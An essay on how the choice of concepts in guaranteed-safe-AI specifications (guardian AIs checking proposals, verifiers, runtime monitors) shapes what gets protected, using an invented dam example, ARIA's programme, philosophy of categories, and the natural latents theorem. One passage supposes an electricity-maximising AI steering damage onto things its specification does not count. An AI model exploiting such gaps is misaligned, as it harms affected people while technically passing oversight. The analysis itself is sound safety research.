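# Natural abstractions and the choice of ontology in AI safety specifications

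## How a safety specification depends on the concepts it is written in

A safety specification is a precise statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. Some researchers want a second AI system, called a guardian AI or gatekeeper, to enforce such specifications. Before an AI system changed the settings of a power grid or opened the sluices of a dam, the gatekeeper would examine the proposed action and block it unless a proof showed that the action met the specification.

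A safety specification can only contain rules about things its vocabulary can express. A rule against harming people, for example, needs some definition of a person and of harm. The objects, properties and relations that a model or specification can refer to are its ontology. (In philosophy, the word means the study of what exists.) Whoever chooses a specification's ontology gains some control over what the guardian AI will later allow other people to do. How much control they gain depends partly on whether they could reasonably have chosen a different ontology. The natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture from AI alignment research, holds that very different learners end up with the same high-level concepts. If it is right, the structure of the world may determine much of a specification's vocabulary, leaving its writers less to choose.

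### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of designs with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs change the world. A safety specification defines, in the world model's terms, which changes are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

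In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which single distribution is correct. The specification is a function $\psi(\pi, m)$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy $\pi$, the rule by which the AI system picks its actions, and a world model $m$. The function takes the model as an argument, not the world itself. The verifier computes or estimates the number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range.

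Without a world model, a verifier can check only how the AI system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a few altered pixels do not change how it classifies an image. It cannot check whether a person gets hurt, because that depends on what the outputs cause in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. They add that it need not be complete, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting. This is circular, because the specification determines how much the model must contain, while the model determines what the specification can refer to. If an author never thinks of something, it will be missing from both, and no inconsistency between them will reveal the omission. Dalrymple and colleagues do require the model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system,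 but only those relevant to the specification, so the requirement does not cover an effect that the specification omits.

The framework grades each part by how much safety an approach would provide if it worked. World models are graded from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and Level 1 has a trained black-box simulator. At Level 2, machine learning generates causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature. At Level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. At Level 4, the model is formally proven to be a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model, so the specification must hold in every possible world.

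Safety specifications can be ranked on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 0 is no specification at all. Level 1 relies on a pool of human judges, Level 2 on rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, and Level 3 on hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties. Level 4 puts logic on top of neural networks that have learned which physical states count as instances of a human concept. At Level 5 an AI system composes the specification from parts that humans have audited, and at Level 6 people write comprehensive rules by hand. A Level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. Only Level 7 rules out missing concepts by definition, and nobody has such a specification. Level 4 is the most directly relevant to convergence, because the training of a network determines what "harm" or "home" refers to. If differently trained networks learn the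 same meanings, the specification's author has less to decide.

Verifiers have the longest scale, from 0 (no guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). The levels in between include various kinds of testing and, at 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure. A higher level makes the guarantee stronger, but the guarantee doesn't cover anything more.

Critics have objected that proofs of this kind apply only to a simplified model and not to the real world. A defence of the framework, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, concedes that the guarantees are relative to a model but replies that the model has to be sound, not exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be accurate without specifying the actual temperature. For the errors that remain, the defence proposes a runtime monitor, which compares events with the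 model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they diverge. This is a decent answer when the model describes something badly, but it doesn't help when the model leaves something out. A model that doesn't include graves contains no false statement about them, so it can be sound, but when a grave floods, the monitor has no prediction to compare with the event.

### A dam under two ontologies

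Dalrymple and colleagues name dams among the critical infrastructure that their approach could protect. In an invented example, an AI system runs a hydroelectric dam and proposes to raise the reservoir by four metres. A guardian AI reviews the plan using an ontology that covers only bodily injury, property and water flow. Its specification requires that the probability of the change injuring anyone over fifty years stay below 1 in 10,000, that the operator compensate every owner for damage, and that the river downstream never drop below a set flow. The plan passes because the verifier puts the probability of injury at no more than 1 in 40,000, finds money set aside for the flooded fields, and finds the flow sufficient.

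Suppose the guardian AI's ontology also includes burial grounds and community ties. The modellers record each burial ground as dry or flooded, and they represent the ties as a network of households linked by kinship, shared worship and mutual help. The specification gains two clauses, which require that no burial ground floods and that at least nine in ten of the links still join households within walking distance of each other. The plan for the higher reservoir now fails the specification, because it would flood one burial ground and scatter a village among three towns.

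Both proofs are valid and use the same hydrology. One shows that the plan satisfies three conditions, and the other shows that it violates two other conditions.

No improvement to the verifier could close the gap, as a little notation shows. Let $X$ be the set of fully detailed states of the valley, and let the narrow ontology be a function $a$ that maps each state $x$ to a summary $a(x)$ of its injuries, property losses and flows. Any specification in the narrow ontology depends on $x$ only through $a(x)$, so it must treat $x$ and $y$ alike whenever $a(x) = a(y)$. Two valleys with the same injuries, losses and flows are therefore a single state under the narrow ontology, even if the burial ground is under water in one and dry in the other. The wide ontology is a finer function $b$ whose summaries determine the narrow ones, so that $a(x) = f(b(x))$ for some function $f$. An author can therefore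 rewrite every narrow specification in the wide ontology, but cannot always do the reverse. The same holds for sequences of states and for probabilities over them.

Concepts limit a specification in exactly this sense, but the limit is easy to overstate. The wide ontology protects nothing by itself. Someone still has to write the clause about burial grounds, and a guardian AI with all five concepts but only the original three clauses would pass the plan. A determined author can also sometimes work around a missing concept. If the model of the water is fine enough, a clause could require zero depth at the graves' map coordinates, though this would protect only those graves and would require an author who has the concept that the ontology lacks. Or the author could enter the burial ground as real estate with a price, but then the flooding would count as a loss that money can compensate, and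 the plan would pass once the operator paid.

A cruder option is to forbid the reservoir to rise at all. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" conditions of this sort, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Such a rule would happen to protect the burial ground, but it would also block many harmless plans. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts a similar tradeoff in biology, where a rule against synthesising any genetic sequence that could help a virus enter human cells would also exclude some useful gene therapies.

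If the specification's author simply forbids "harm", meaning the word to cover graves and villages, someone still has to decide what counts as harm. A condition that a specification can test is a predicate, and Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague one, with borderline cases where people dispute whether anyone has been harmed. A flooded burial ground is plausibly such a case. Formalising the predicate means either deciding the dispute or substituting a measurable proxy such as injury. Proxies are also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks the real thing in ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. An AI system that seeks the most electricity within the narrow specification will tend to choose plans whose damage falls on things the specification does not count.

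This can happen even when the modellers act in good faith, because hydrologists have good equations for rivers and nobody has comparable equations for kinship. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as best suited to domains with solid science, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Dalrymple and colleagues would allow weaker models for the social parts of a system alongside strong ones for the engineering. This helps only if someone decides to model the social parts.

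### Language, ontology and threshold

The author of a specification makes at least three choices, and a single formula can show all of them. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), offers this sample:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \Omega}\Big(\exists v{:}V\;\; \text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S \mapsto \text{AIController})(\omega)\big) \wedge \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S \mapsto \text{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\Big) < 10^{-4}$$

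The specification compares two runs of the world model under the same unknown circumstances $\omega$, one with the AI system in control and one with the AI system doing nothing. The probability that someone is harmed in the first run who would not have been harmed in the second must be below 1 in 10,000.

The formal language supplies "there exists", "and", "not", the expectation, and the comparison of two runs. The ontology supplies $V$, the population whose members can come to harm, and the predicate "Harmed". The threshold is $10^{-4}$. Any one of these can change while the others stay fixed. If $V$ contains only living individuals, the scattered village counts as separate people, each of whom may be unharmed. If $V$ also includes communities, and harm to a community is suitably defined, the same plan can fail the specification even though the formal language and the threshold are unchanged.

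The language and the ontology are not completely separate. The language allows a comparison with inaction, but an author has to decide what inaction means. For a dam, it could mean leaving the gates where they are or handing them to human operators. Each language also makes some ontologies easier to build than others. Differential equations, for example, can describe a water level in one line but are awkward for describing a kinship network.

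Of the three choices, the threshold is the easiest to argue about, because a regulator who thinks 1 in 10,000 is too lax can point at the number. Dalrymple and colleagues count such openness as a main benefit of their approach, since outsiders can inspect an explicit specification and challenge its assumptions. A missing concept is harder to challenge because it does not appear in the specification, and only a reader who already cares about the thing left out will notice. Someone from the valley would notice at once what an auditor in the capital might miss. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks" first in its list of gaps in AI regulation, which means choosing an ontology for the harms and thresholds for the risks.

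An author's discretion is the range of specifications that the author could adopt without any rule or outside test excluding them. Designer power is the ability to use that discretion to change what a guardian AI permits or forbids other people to do. Discretion does not always bring designer power. For example, an author who can choose to measure the reservoir in feet or metres has no power through that choice, since every verdict stays the same. Being free to include or omit burial grounds does give the author power, because that choice can change the verdicts.

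### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

The largest attempt to build these tools that bears on ontology is ARIA's own programme, which has £59 million in backing according to its public page, *Safeguarded AI*. From the start, the programme declined to write down an ontology. Dalrymple wanted a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people and AI systems can state many different ontologies. He gave differential equations and the Semantic Web (a set of standards for labelling data on the internet) as existing examples. He took his reason from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that because the world is endlessly complex, engineers should build in methods for capturing that complexity rather than the content itself.

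Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, keeps the aim in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. She wants a common substrate that can host differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and other modelling languages, and combine them in one model. She compares the project, at its most ambitious, to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, from which the database language SQL grew. For the dam, a relational database can hold a table of burial grounds as easily as a table of turbines, but the user decides which tables to create. A meta-ontology likewise settles most of the choice of formal language but leaves the ontology and the thresholds to whoever builds each application. ARIA thus passes much of its potential designer power to each application's authors.

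As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A small, simple program can check a proof no matter what produced it, so nobody has to trust the prover, but no program can check that the specification was the right one to prove. Ammann notes that specifications include choices about acceptable risk and about trade-offs between competing preferences, and she wants the people affected to deliberate over them. The concepts have to be chosen before anyone can weigh those trade-offs, because people can't use a model that includes only electricity to weigh a burial ground against cheaper electricity.

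The programme's ambitions have changed since 2024, when Dalrymple hoped for a global scientific consensus that the world could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, reach safety from rogue AI in under fifteen years, and still collect more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. He argued that such a consensus would make it in the leading players' interest to cooperate. By late 2025, AI was advancing faster than he had planned for. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he no longer saw much value in paying a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning part, because he expected general models to acquire many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million into the modelling and proof tools. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely, and has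 turned the programme towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA also says its earlier hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available has proved false.

A single specification with worldwide force looks less likely than it did in 2024, so one group of designers seems less likely to hold power over everyone. Many separate specifications for particular systems look more likely, but people in a village below a dam would still be subject to the one specification that governs that dam. The problem is also close to its mildest in cybersecurity. Engineers invented the objects that software specifications refer to, such as memory addresses and access rights, and gave them exact definitions, which a concept like "community" lacks.

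### The argument from shared concepts

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a system and drops the rest. The function $a$ that reduced the valley to injuries, losses and flows was one, and there are more possible abstractions of a valley than anyone could list. Predictive success alone does not pick one out. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, recall a point that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, that two models can agree on every testable prediction and differ completely inside. They may differ in their latent variables, the quantities a model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. (Wentworth and Lorell propose a class of latent variables that escapes the difficulty, natural latents, which make the parts of a system independent of each other and which an observer can read off from each part alone.)

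If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, learners mostly avoid this difficulty in practice. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, begins with the observation that little information about a system matters far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but only its angle of rotation is needed to predict the rest of the gearbox. Balls bouncing in a box keep their number and total energy, while chaos soon erases everything else about how they started. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: that most physical systems have such small summaries of what matters far away, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and that a wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same ones. He presented it as an empirical conjecture that could not yet be tested because the tools did not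 exist. A later critical review, *Natural Abstractions*, summarizes the central claim as the idea that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

A natural abstraction is one that the structure of the world makes useful to almost any learner, whereas a convergent abstraction is one that learners share because they had similar data, pressures or designs, whether or not it is natural. For example, two AI systems that learned from the same English text may agree about what a "weekend" is, but their agreement is poor evidence that the concept is a natural abstraction.

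Wentworth's interest was in alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, hardly ever about quantum states, so a machine that served human values would need those concepts, and if the hypothesis holds it will have them. Getting from there to the power of a specification's authors takes more steps. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Diverse learners converge on the same abstractions.
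2. This convergence makes the choice of ontology less arbitrary.
3. A less arbitrary choice of ontology gives designers less power over what a guardian AI permits.
4. The shared abstractions can express what deserves protection.

The argument fails if any of premises 1 to 3 is false. For example, learners might converge, as premise 1 says, but on so many concepts that an author could still pick the convenient ones, and designer power would hardly shrink. Even if the ontology were fixed, the author might still be free to move the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

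Premise 4 is separate from the chain. In Wentworth's version, the natural concepts are exactly the inputs to human values. Water flow is a very safe candidate for a shared concept, and bodily injury is probably almost as safe. A burial ground is a harder case, because a learner could predict a great deal about a valley's soil and river without ever distinguishing the burial ground from the land around it. If the chain holds but premise 4 fails, the narrow ontology becomes the only defensible one. The graves are still flooded, and the operator can now tell the village that no one chose to leave them out of the ontology.

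## What it means for a choice of concepts to be arbitrary

According to premise 2, an ontology that diverse learners share is a less arbitrary choice than one they don't. But people call a choice arbitrary for several reasons, some of them harmless. They may mean that either option would work equally well, as with metres and feet, that the evidence doesn't settle the choice, or that the choice depends on what the chooser wants the concepts for. They may also be accusing the chooser of picking a definition to favour someone.

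### Four ways for a predicate to be arbitrary

Changing units gives an author no designer power if the conversion is exact. Suppose a dam's specification forbids any plan that makes the predicate "the reservoir is above 40 metres" true. An author who rounds the limit to 130 feet, or about 39.6 metres, also lowers the threshold, so the specification now forbids a level of 39.8 metres that the original allowed.

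When the evidence leaves a choice of concepts open, that choice can still affect what a specification permits. Suppose a specification says that fewer than one in 10,000 members of the population may come to harm over fifty years, and a plan would injure one of a village's 1,000 people for one year. The members could be people or person-years, the years of individual lives that epidemiologists often count. Both descriptions fit the same events, and no observation could show that one is correct. If the members are people, the plan harms one in 1,000 and fails. If they are person-years, and everyone lives through the whole period, it harms one in 50,000 and passes. Under a rule that nobody may come to harm at all, the two ontologies would give the same verdict, because a person comes to harm exactly when some year of that person's life does. An open choice like this therefore gives a specification's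 author power over the verdict only when the verdict depends on how the ontology divides things up, as it does when a rule uses counts or proportions.

What counts as a poison depends on the purpose of the category. The blogger Zack Davis (2021) points out in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* that a mind studying chemistry with no interest in humans would have no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. People group them because they care about human health. Theobromine, a compound in chocolate, is harmless to humans in normal amounts but can kill a dog. If a guardian AI at a food factory blocks any product that contains a poison, whether it blocks chocolate depends on whose health the author of the rule had in mind. The author chooses whose health counts, and toxicology then determines which products are blocked.

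"Person" is harder, because it serves several purposes at once. *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* (2025) observes that asking whether an embryo is a person stands in for several other questions, such as whether abortion in a given week should be illegal, whether it is immoral, and whether the law should let people discard an embryo in vitro. Someone could reasonably treat the embryo as a person for one of these questions and not for another. A specification that used the single predicate "person" in every clause would force the same treatment in all of them, so an author has power even in deciding how many predicates to use.

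Davis illustrates a choice made to favour someone with an invented factory that sorts objects into "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and full of vanadium, and "rubes", which are none of these. The factory pays its supplier $2 for each object that a classifier labels a blegg and $1 for each it labels a rube. The engineer who programs the classifier also part-owns the supplier, and widens the definition of a blegg slightly, but not enough for anyone to notice. A dam operator could similarly define a "resident" as a registered landowner, so that flooding a tenant's home would not count as harm to a resident.

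This is clearly designer power, but it does not come from the bad motive. An honest author might use the land registry because it was the only list available, and the tenants would be no better protected. Favouritism is one use of discretion, which usually exists already because the evidence does not settle the choice, purposes conflict, or nobody is checking. Shared concepts could still make favouritism easier to spot. If everyone else counts tenants as residents, an operator who excludes them has to explain why.

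### Grue and gavagai

Two arguments suggest that no amount of evidence could remove an author's discretion. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined the predicate "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a future date $t$, say 1 January 2036, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support two predictions about emeralds first examined after $t$, that they will be green and that they will be blue.

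The natural objection to "grue" is that its definition contains a date and an "or", while "green" is simple. Goodman answered that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" cover blue things observed before $t$ and green things otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before $t$, and otherwise bleen", and would think "green" the contrived word. Richard Swinburne replied that anyone can tell whether a thing is green without knowing the date, which isn't true of grue. Goodman's own solution was that people are entitled to project a predicate to new cases if it is entrenched, meaning that they have successfully projected it many times before. That explains why English speakers prefer "green", but a community with a different history would have no reason to agree.

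W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that incompatible translations of a language could fit everything a speaker would ever say, and that there would be no further fact about which was right. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit parts" or "momentary stage of a rabbit". Pointing will not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one will not help either, because the linguist first has to translate "the same" and can adjust that translation to suit any of the three meanings.

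For a guardian AI the two problems differ in one important way. Green and grue make different predictions, so after $t$ somebody will find out which was wrong, although the guardian AI may have approved something disastrous by then. Rabbits and rabbit stages never come apart in any observation, and neither do people and person-years. More data can't help with those. (Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents is partly an attempt to state conditions under which two learners' concepts must translate into each other anyway.)

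People do agree on rabbits. In a later essay, "Natural Kinds", Quine suggested that humans share an inborn sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection favoured the versions of it that led to good predictions. This gives premise 1 some support, but it explains agreement among creatures with a common evolutionary past and doesn't show that a machine with a different past would group things the same way.

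### Natural properties and causal clusters

David Lewis thought that the missing ingredient was in the world. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he proposed that a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. Things that share them really are alike, and physics tries to list them, with mass and charge as likely examples. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how complicated their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Green is more natural than grue whatever language anyone happens to speak, which breaks the symmetry that Goodman relied on. Lewis also used naturalness against Quine. When several meanings fit the way people use a word, the word refers to the most natural of them, so "gavagai" means rabbit. (Some philosophers have tried the same move on moral words.)

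In *Writing the Book of the World*, Sider describes this realism about predicates as fairly widely accepted and extends it to logic. He invents a quantifier, "there schmexists", which is true of any property that some predicate in his book expresses, and holds that it is to "there exists" what grue is to green. If he is right, a specification's formal language, like its ontology, can be more or less natural.

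Lewis's reply gives someone writing a specification less guidance than it seems to. Lewis claims that some ontologies are objectively better but gives no test for identifying them, and the evidence that failed to rule out grue can't directly show which ontologies are natural either. His reply also works best for concepts close to physics. Definitions of "injury" and "burial ground" in terms of mass and charge would both be unimaginably long, and nobody can compare their lengths.

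The usual image for Lewis's idea is Plato's butcher, who cuts an animal at its joints. *Plato's joints* takes the image literally, considers skeletons as both butchers and biologists see them, and finds no single natural way to divide the body into skeletal parts. This doesn't refute Lewis, because his natural properties are more basic than bones, but it is a reason to be cautious about expecting unique natural divisions at the scale of everyday objects.

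Richard Boyd's account suits that scale better. He argued that many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some causal mechanism. Members of a species resemble one another because they interbreed, inherit from common ancestors and live under similar pressures. No single property is essential, so a dog with three legs is still a dog. Knowing that an animal is a dog supports many predictions about it, and the mechanism explains why they succeed, whereas grue things have no such mechanism.

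A village could be a kind in this sense, although it isn't a category in physics. Suppose relatives worship together, and families who worship together help one another with the harvest, which keeps them living close by. Each tie then supports the others. If a new reservoir scatters the households, the ties no longer sustain one another. On Boyd's account, an author who leaves "community" out of the ontology has missed a real feature of the valley. But Boyd also thought that which clusters count as kinds depends partly on what a discipline is trying to explain. A hydrologist doesn't need the concept of kinship, so the choice of concepts still depends partly on what the author wants the model to do.

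### Whales, onions and marsupial mice

The philosopher John Dupré goes further and defends what he calls promiscuous realism, the view that many classifications that cut across one another can be equally real. *Are Whales Fish?* disputes the common belief that scientists discovered that whales are not fish. Scientists discovered that whales are mammals, which would exclude them from the fish only if "fish" were also a scientific category, and Dupré argues that it isn't. Sharks and salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey. The dictionary definition, a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills, also fails, since some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water and one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. Even "whale" is an odd category biologically, because toothed whales are more closely related to dolphins than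 to baleen whales. Dupré thinks people leave dolphins out because they are too small.

Dupré concedes that whales are not fish today, because educated speakers no longer call them fish, but he argues that biology did not require this change. Children could have learned that whales are mammalian fish, which would have taught them that whales are warm-blooded and suckle their young without suggesting that "fish" is a scientific term. Biologists have no reason to group together all the plants that people call onions, but there are presumably objective facts about which plants suit a stew. He also thinks that marsupial mice are mice, although they are very distant relatives of other mice.

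If everyday categories do drift towards the scientific ones, Dupré thinks this will reflect the power of science over other ways of knowing rather than gradual agreement on an objective reality. The resulting categories would be convergent abstractions but not natural ones. On this view, an observer who saw that everyone now excludes whales from the fish would be wrong to infer that the boundary exists in nature.

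In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, Davis (2021) defends classification by descent as more cohesive. Life in the water explains why dolphins and tuna both have fins and a streamlined shape, but common ancestry explains far more shared features, including many that nobody has looked at yet. A category based on ancestry therefore supports more predictions. One reader replied that other people will sometimes care about different regularities, which is roughly what Dupré would say about the onions. Both can be right, because the category that is best for most predictions may still be wrong for a cook.

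Money can depend on how things are classified. Dupré mentions a nineteenth-century New York court case over whether a tax on fish oil applied to whale oil. The two sides could have agreed on every fact about whales and still disagreed about whether the tax was owed.

### The dispute between Alexander and Davis

None of these authors thinks that every choice of concepts is as good as any other. That extreme view is called conventionalism, and in its strongest form, according to *Boundaries in Reality* (2012), it treats the world as "dough" for people to cut. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander can sound like a conventionalist in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014). He imagines a visitor telling King Solomon that whales are *behemah*, land animals, because of their genes and their tiny hairs. Solomon doesn't care about the hairs; he needs to know which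 ministry should manage whale oil, and the Ministry of *Dag*, which handles finned sea creatures, has the ships. He could learn all of genetics and still put whales under *dag* without believing anything false.

Alexander compares categories to national borders. People can negotiate whose territory the Zambezi is, but not whether it is full of hippos. A border can't be false, though it can be foolish given the aims of whoever draws it. Alexander was writing about how to classify transgender people. He argued that if classifying them by the gender they identify with would spare them great suffering, that is a good reason to do so, and doing so breaks no rule of rationality.

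Davis later wrote in the *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* that his 2019 essay "Where to Draw the Boundaries?" was a "stealth reply" to Alexander. He thought people were getting the philosophy of language wrong for political convenience, and that claims such as "trans women are women" needed empirical argument and could not be made true by definition.

Davis's more general objection is that a category is a compressed set of predictions. If someone shouts "dolphin", the hearer expects fins and a tail. Changing what the word covers changes what the hearer should expect, and some groupings lead to much worse predictions than others. Davis illustrates this with a whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely. The best guess is 4.5, with an average squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even gives exactly one bit of information, and so does learning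 whether it is above 4. But odd and even numbers are both spread over the whole range, so learning "odd" or "even" reduces the error only to 5, while learning which half the number is in reduces it to 1.25.

The same happens in the blegg factory. Before anyone labels an object, the average squared error in predicting its features is about 13.63. The ordinary categories reduce this to 1.38, while a gerrymandered version with irregular boundaries reduces it only to 4.12. Purposes matter because somebody has to decide which features are worth predicting. But even if the factory no longer needs to predict colour, the ordinary categories predict better, with an error of 0.69 against 1.81. The gerrymandered ones score better only when Davis changes the score to reward the supplier's revenue as well as accuracy.

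Davis and Alexander disagree mainly about whether the effects of applying a label, such as a payment or a comforted patient, can justify a choice of category. Davis lets purposes decide which features a category should predict, but he objects to choosing a category for those effects. He regards that as a form of deception, though sometimes a rational one, and thinks people should notice that they are doing it. Alexander thinks the effects can be good reasons for the choice. The two are closer on how much freedom there is in choosing categories. In a note that Davis dates to December 2019, Alexander added that plausible definitions will usually be limited to "a few possibilities suggested by the territory", with growing penalties for straying further from them.

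Each of them seems right about a different part of a guardian AI's design. Davis's standard fits the world model well, because a world model exists to predict and gerrymandered categories will make its forecasts wrong. A predicate in the specification has a different purpose. Suppose the author must decide whether a protected burial ground ends at the wall or includes the unmarked graves outside it. Davis objects to the border analogy because countries are not predictive models, but neither is a protected zone. It marks where people may not flood, and the label exists for the effects of applying it, so the author can't avoid considering those effects.

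Davis's suspicion is still useful because it raises the question of who gains when a definition departs from the one that predicts best. Publishing the definition is not enough of a safeguard. In another of his examples, a dealer openly counts silver bars with odd serial numbers as "gold". The buyer knows this and isn't surprised by the delivery, but still gets less gold.

Dalrymple has looked for predicates that would leave less to choose. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024; davidad is Dalrymple's online name), he hopes to use the boundaries of living things and other agents to formalise rules against harming them or disrespecting their autonomy. Skin is a boundary that almost any learner would probably find. A commenter on the exchange points out that other boundaries, such as the limits of property or of a community's sovereignty, are matters of preference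 and vary with culture and law. Dalrymple mainly intends people to help create the ontology.

### What premise 2 needs

A unique natural ontology would make the choice less arbitrary, but premise 2 requires much less than that, and the case for one is weak. Lewis offers uniqueness at the level of physics, but a specification about villages won't be written in the terms of physics. Boyd and Dupré both leave room for several good classifications of things like whales and onions.

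The premise is only that the choice becomes *less* arbitrary, so a short list of acceptable ontologies is enough to support it. Any reasonable test would exclude Alexander's hopeless category of "fish" that contains herring, dragonflies and asteroids, along with grue and the engineer's bleggs. An author who can no longer use such categories has less discretion than before. But the length of the list matters less than how much the verdicts differ from one ontology on it to another. In the whale oil case there were only two serious answers, and the whole tax depended on which one the court chose.

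The argument about fish obscures the fact that an ontology can include more than one classification. A world model can record both that an animal lives in the sea and that it is a mammal, so its author seldom has to choose between the two. The more important decision is what to leave out. The narrow ontology for the dam covered bodily injury, property and water flow. None of these concepts is gerrymandered, so a list of permitted concepts would not have ruled it out. Premise 2 can constrain the author only if it includes a list of concepts that a model of the valley *must* contain. Convergence could supply that list only if learners trying to predict the valley, including the people in it, regularly formed concepts such as "village" and "burial ground".

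## When a concept is guaranteed to translate between learners

Two AI systems could make identical predictions about a valley even though one has a concept of a village and the other has nothing corresponding to it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this cannot happen if the first system's concept is a natural latent and the second system meets certain conditions. The second system must then have the concept too, at least in the sense that someone could work it out from the second system's concepts. This theorem gives some mathematical support to premise 1, that diverse learners converge on the same abstractions. But it is narrower than the premise, and which concepts it covers depends on how the two systems divide up what they observe.

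### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell call their two learners Alice and Bob. Both reason by probability theory and observe the same data $X$, which has two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. For example, $X_1$ could be this morning's readings from instruments at the north end of a reservoir, and $X_2$ the readings from instruments at the south end. Alice's model explains the readings with a latent variable $\Lambda^A$, and Bob's model explains them with $\Lambda^B$, which may look nothing like $\Lambda^A$.

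The theorem places three conditions on Alice and Bob. They must give every possible set of readings the same probability, though they may disagree about things outside $X$. They must agree on how to divide $X$ into parts. And each of their latents must be a mediator, which means that it accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Once Alice knows the value of her latent, looking at the north end no longer helps her predict the south end:

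$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda^A] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda^A]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda^A]$$

On a calm day, the water level is a mediator because the small ripples at one end are independent of those at the other.

Alice's latent translates if it is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his latent could in principle work out the value of hers. Because she doesn't know which latent Bob uses, she wants a guarantee that holds for every latent he could use under the conditions.

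She gets one if her latent is also redundant, meaning that either part alone determines its value. In symbols, $\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Anyone can read the water level at either end of the reservoir, so the level is redundant as well as a mediator. A latent with both properties is called a natural latent. Many latents have only one of these properties. Two rolls of a loaded die are independent given its bias, but nobody can read the bias off a single roll. In a photograph of a bicycle, almost any small patch of the frame shows its colour, but two patches also share the lighting, so the colour doesn't account for everything they have in common.

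### The proof in both directions

The central step is to show that any mediator determines any redundant quantity. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and let $R$ be redundant, so that $R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. For any fixed value of $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal $R$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows exactly one value of $R$, so $R$ is a function of $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as the only channel between the two parts, so any information contained in both must have gone through it.

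Alice's natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent is a mediator, so Bob's latent determines hers, whatever else it contains. He might track the water level along with an unrelated die roll, or he might track the position of every drop of water between the two ends instead of the level. Either way, anyone with that information could work out the level. If Bob's latent is also natural, the same argument applies in reverse, so each latent determines the other.

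Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob can choose any mediator, and $X_1$ itself is one, because once he knows $X_1$, $X_2$ cannot help him predict it. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could choose, it must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well. It therefore satisfies the redundancy condition, and since it was already assumed to be a mediator, it is natural.

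The guarantee requires only that Alice's latent be redundant. Her latent has to be a mediator only because the set-up requires this of both learners' latents. A simpler quantity, such as whether the water is above 40 metres, doesn't explain everything the two ends have in common, but it can be determined from either end alone, so every mediator determines it. Therefore, if a concept is a natural latent, the predicates that a specification's author can define from it translate too.

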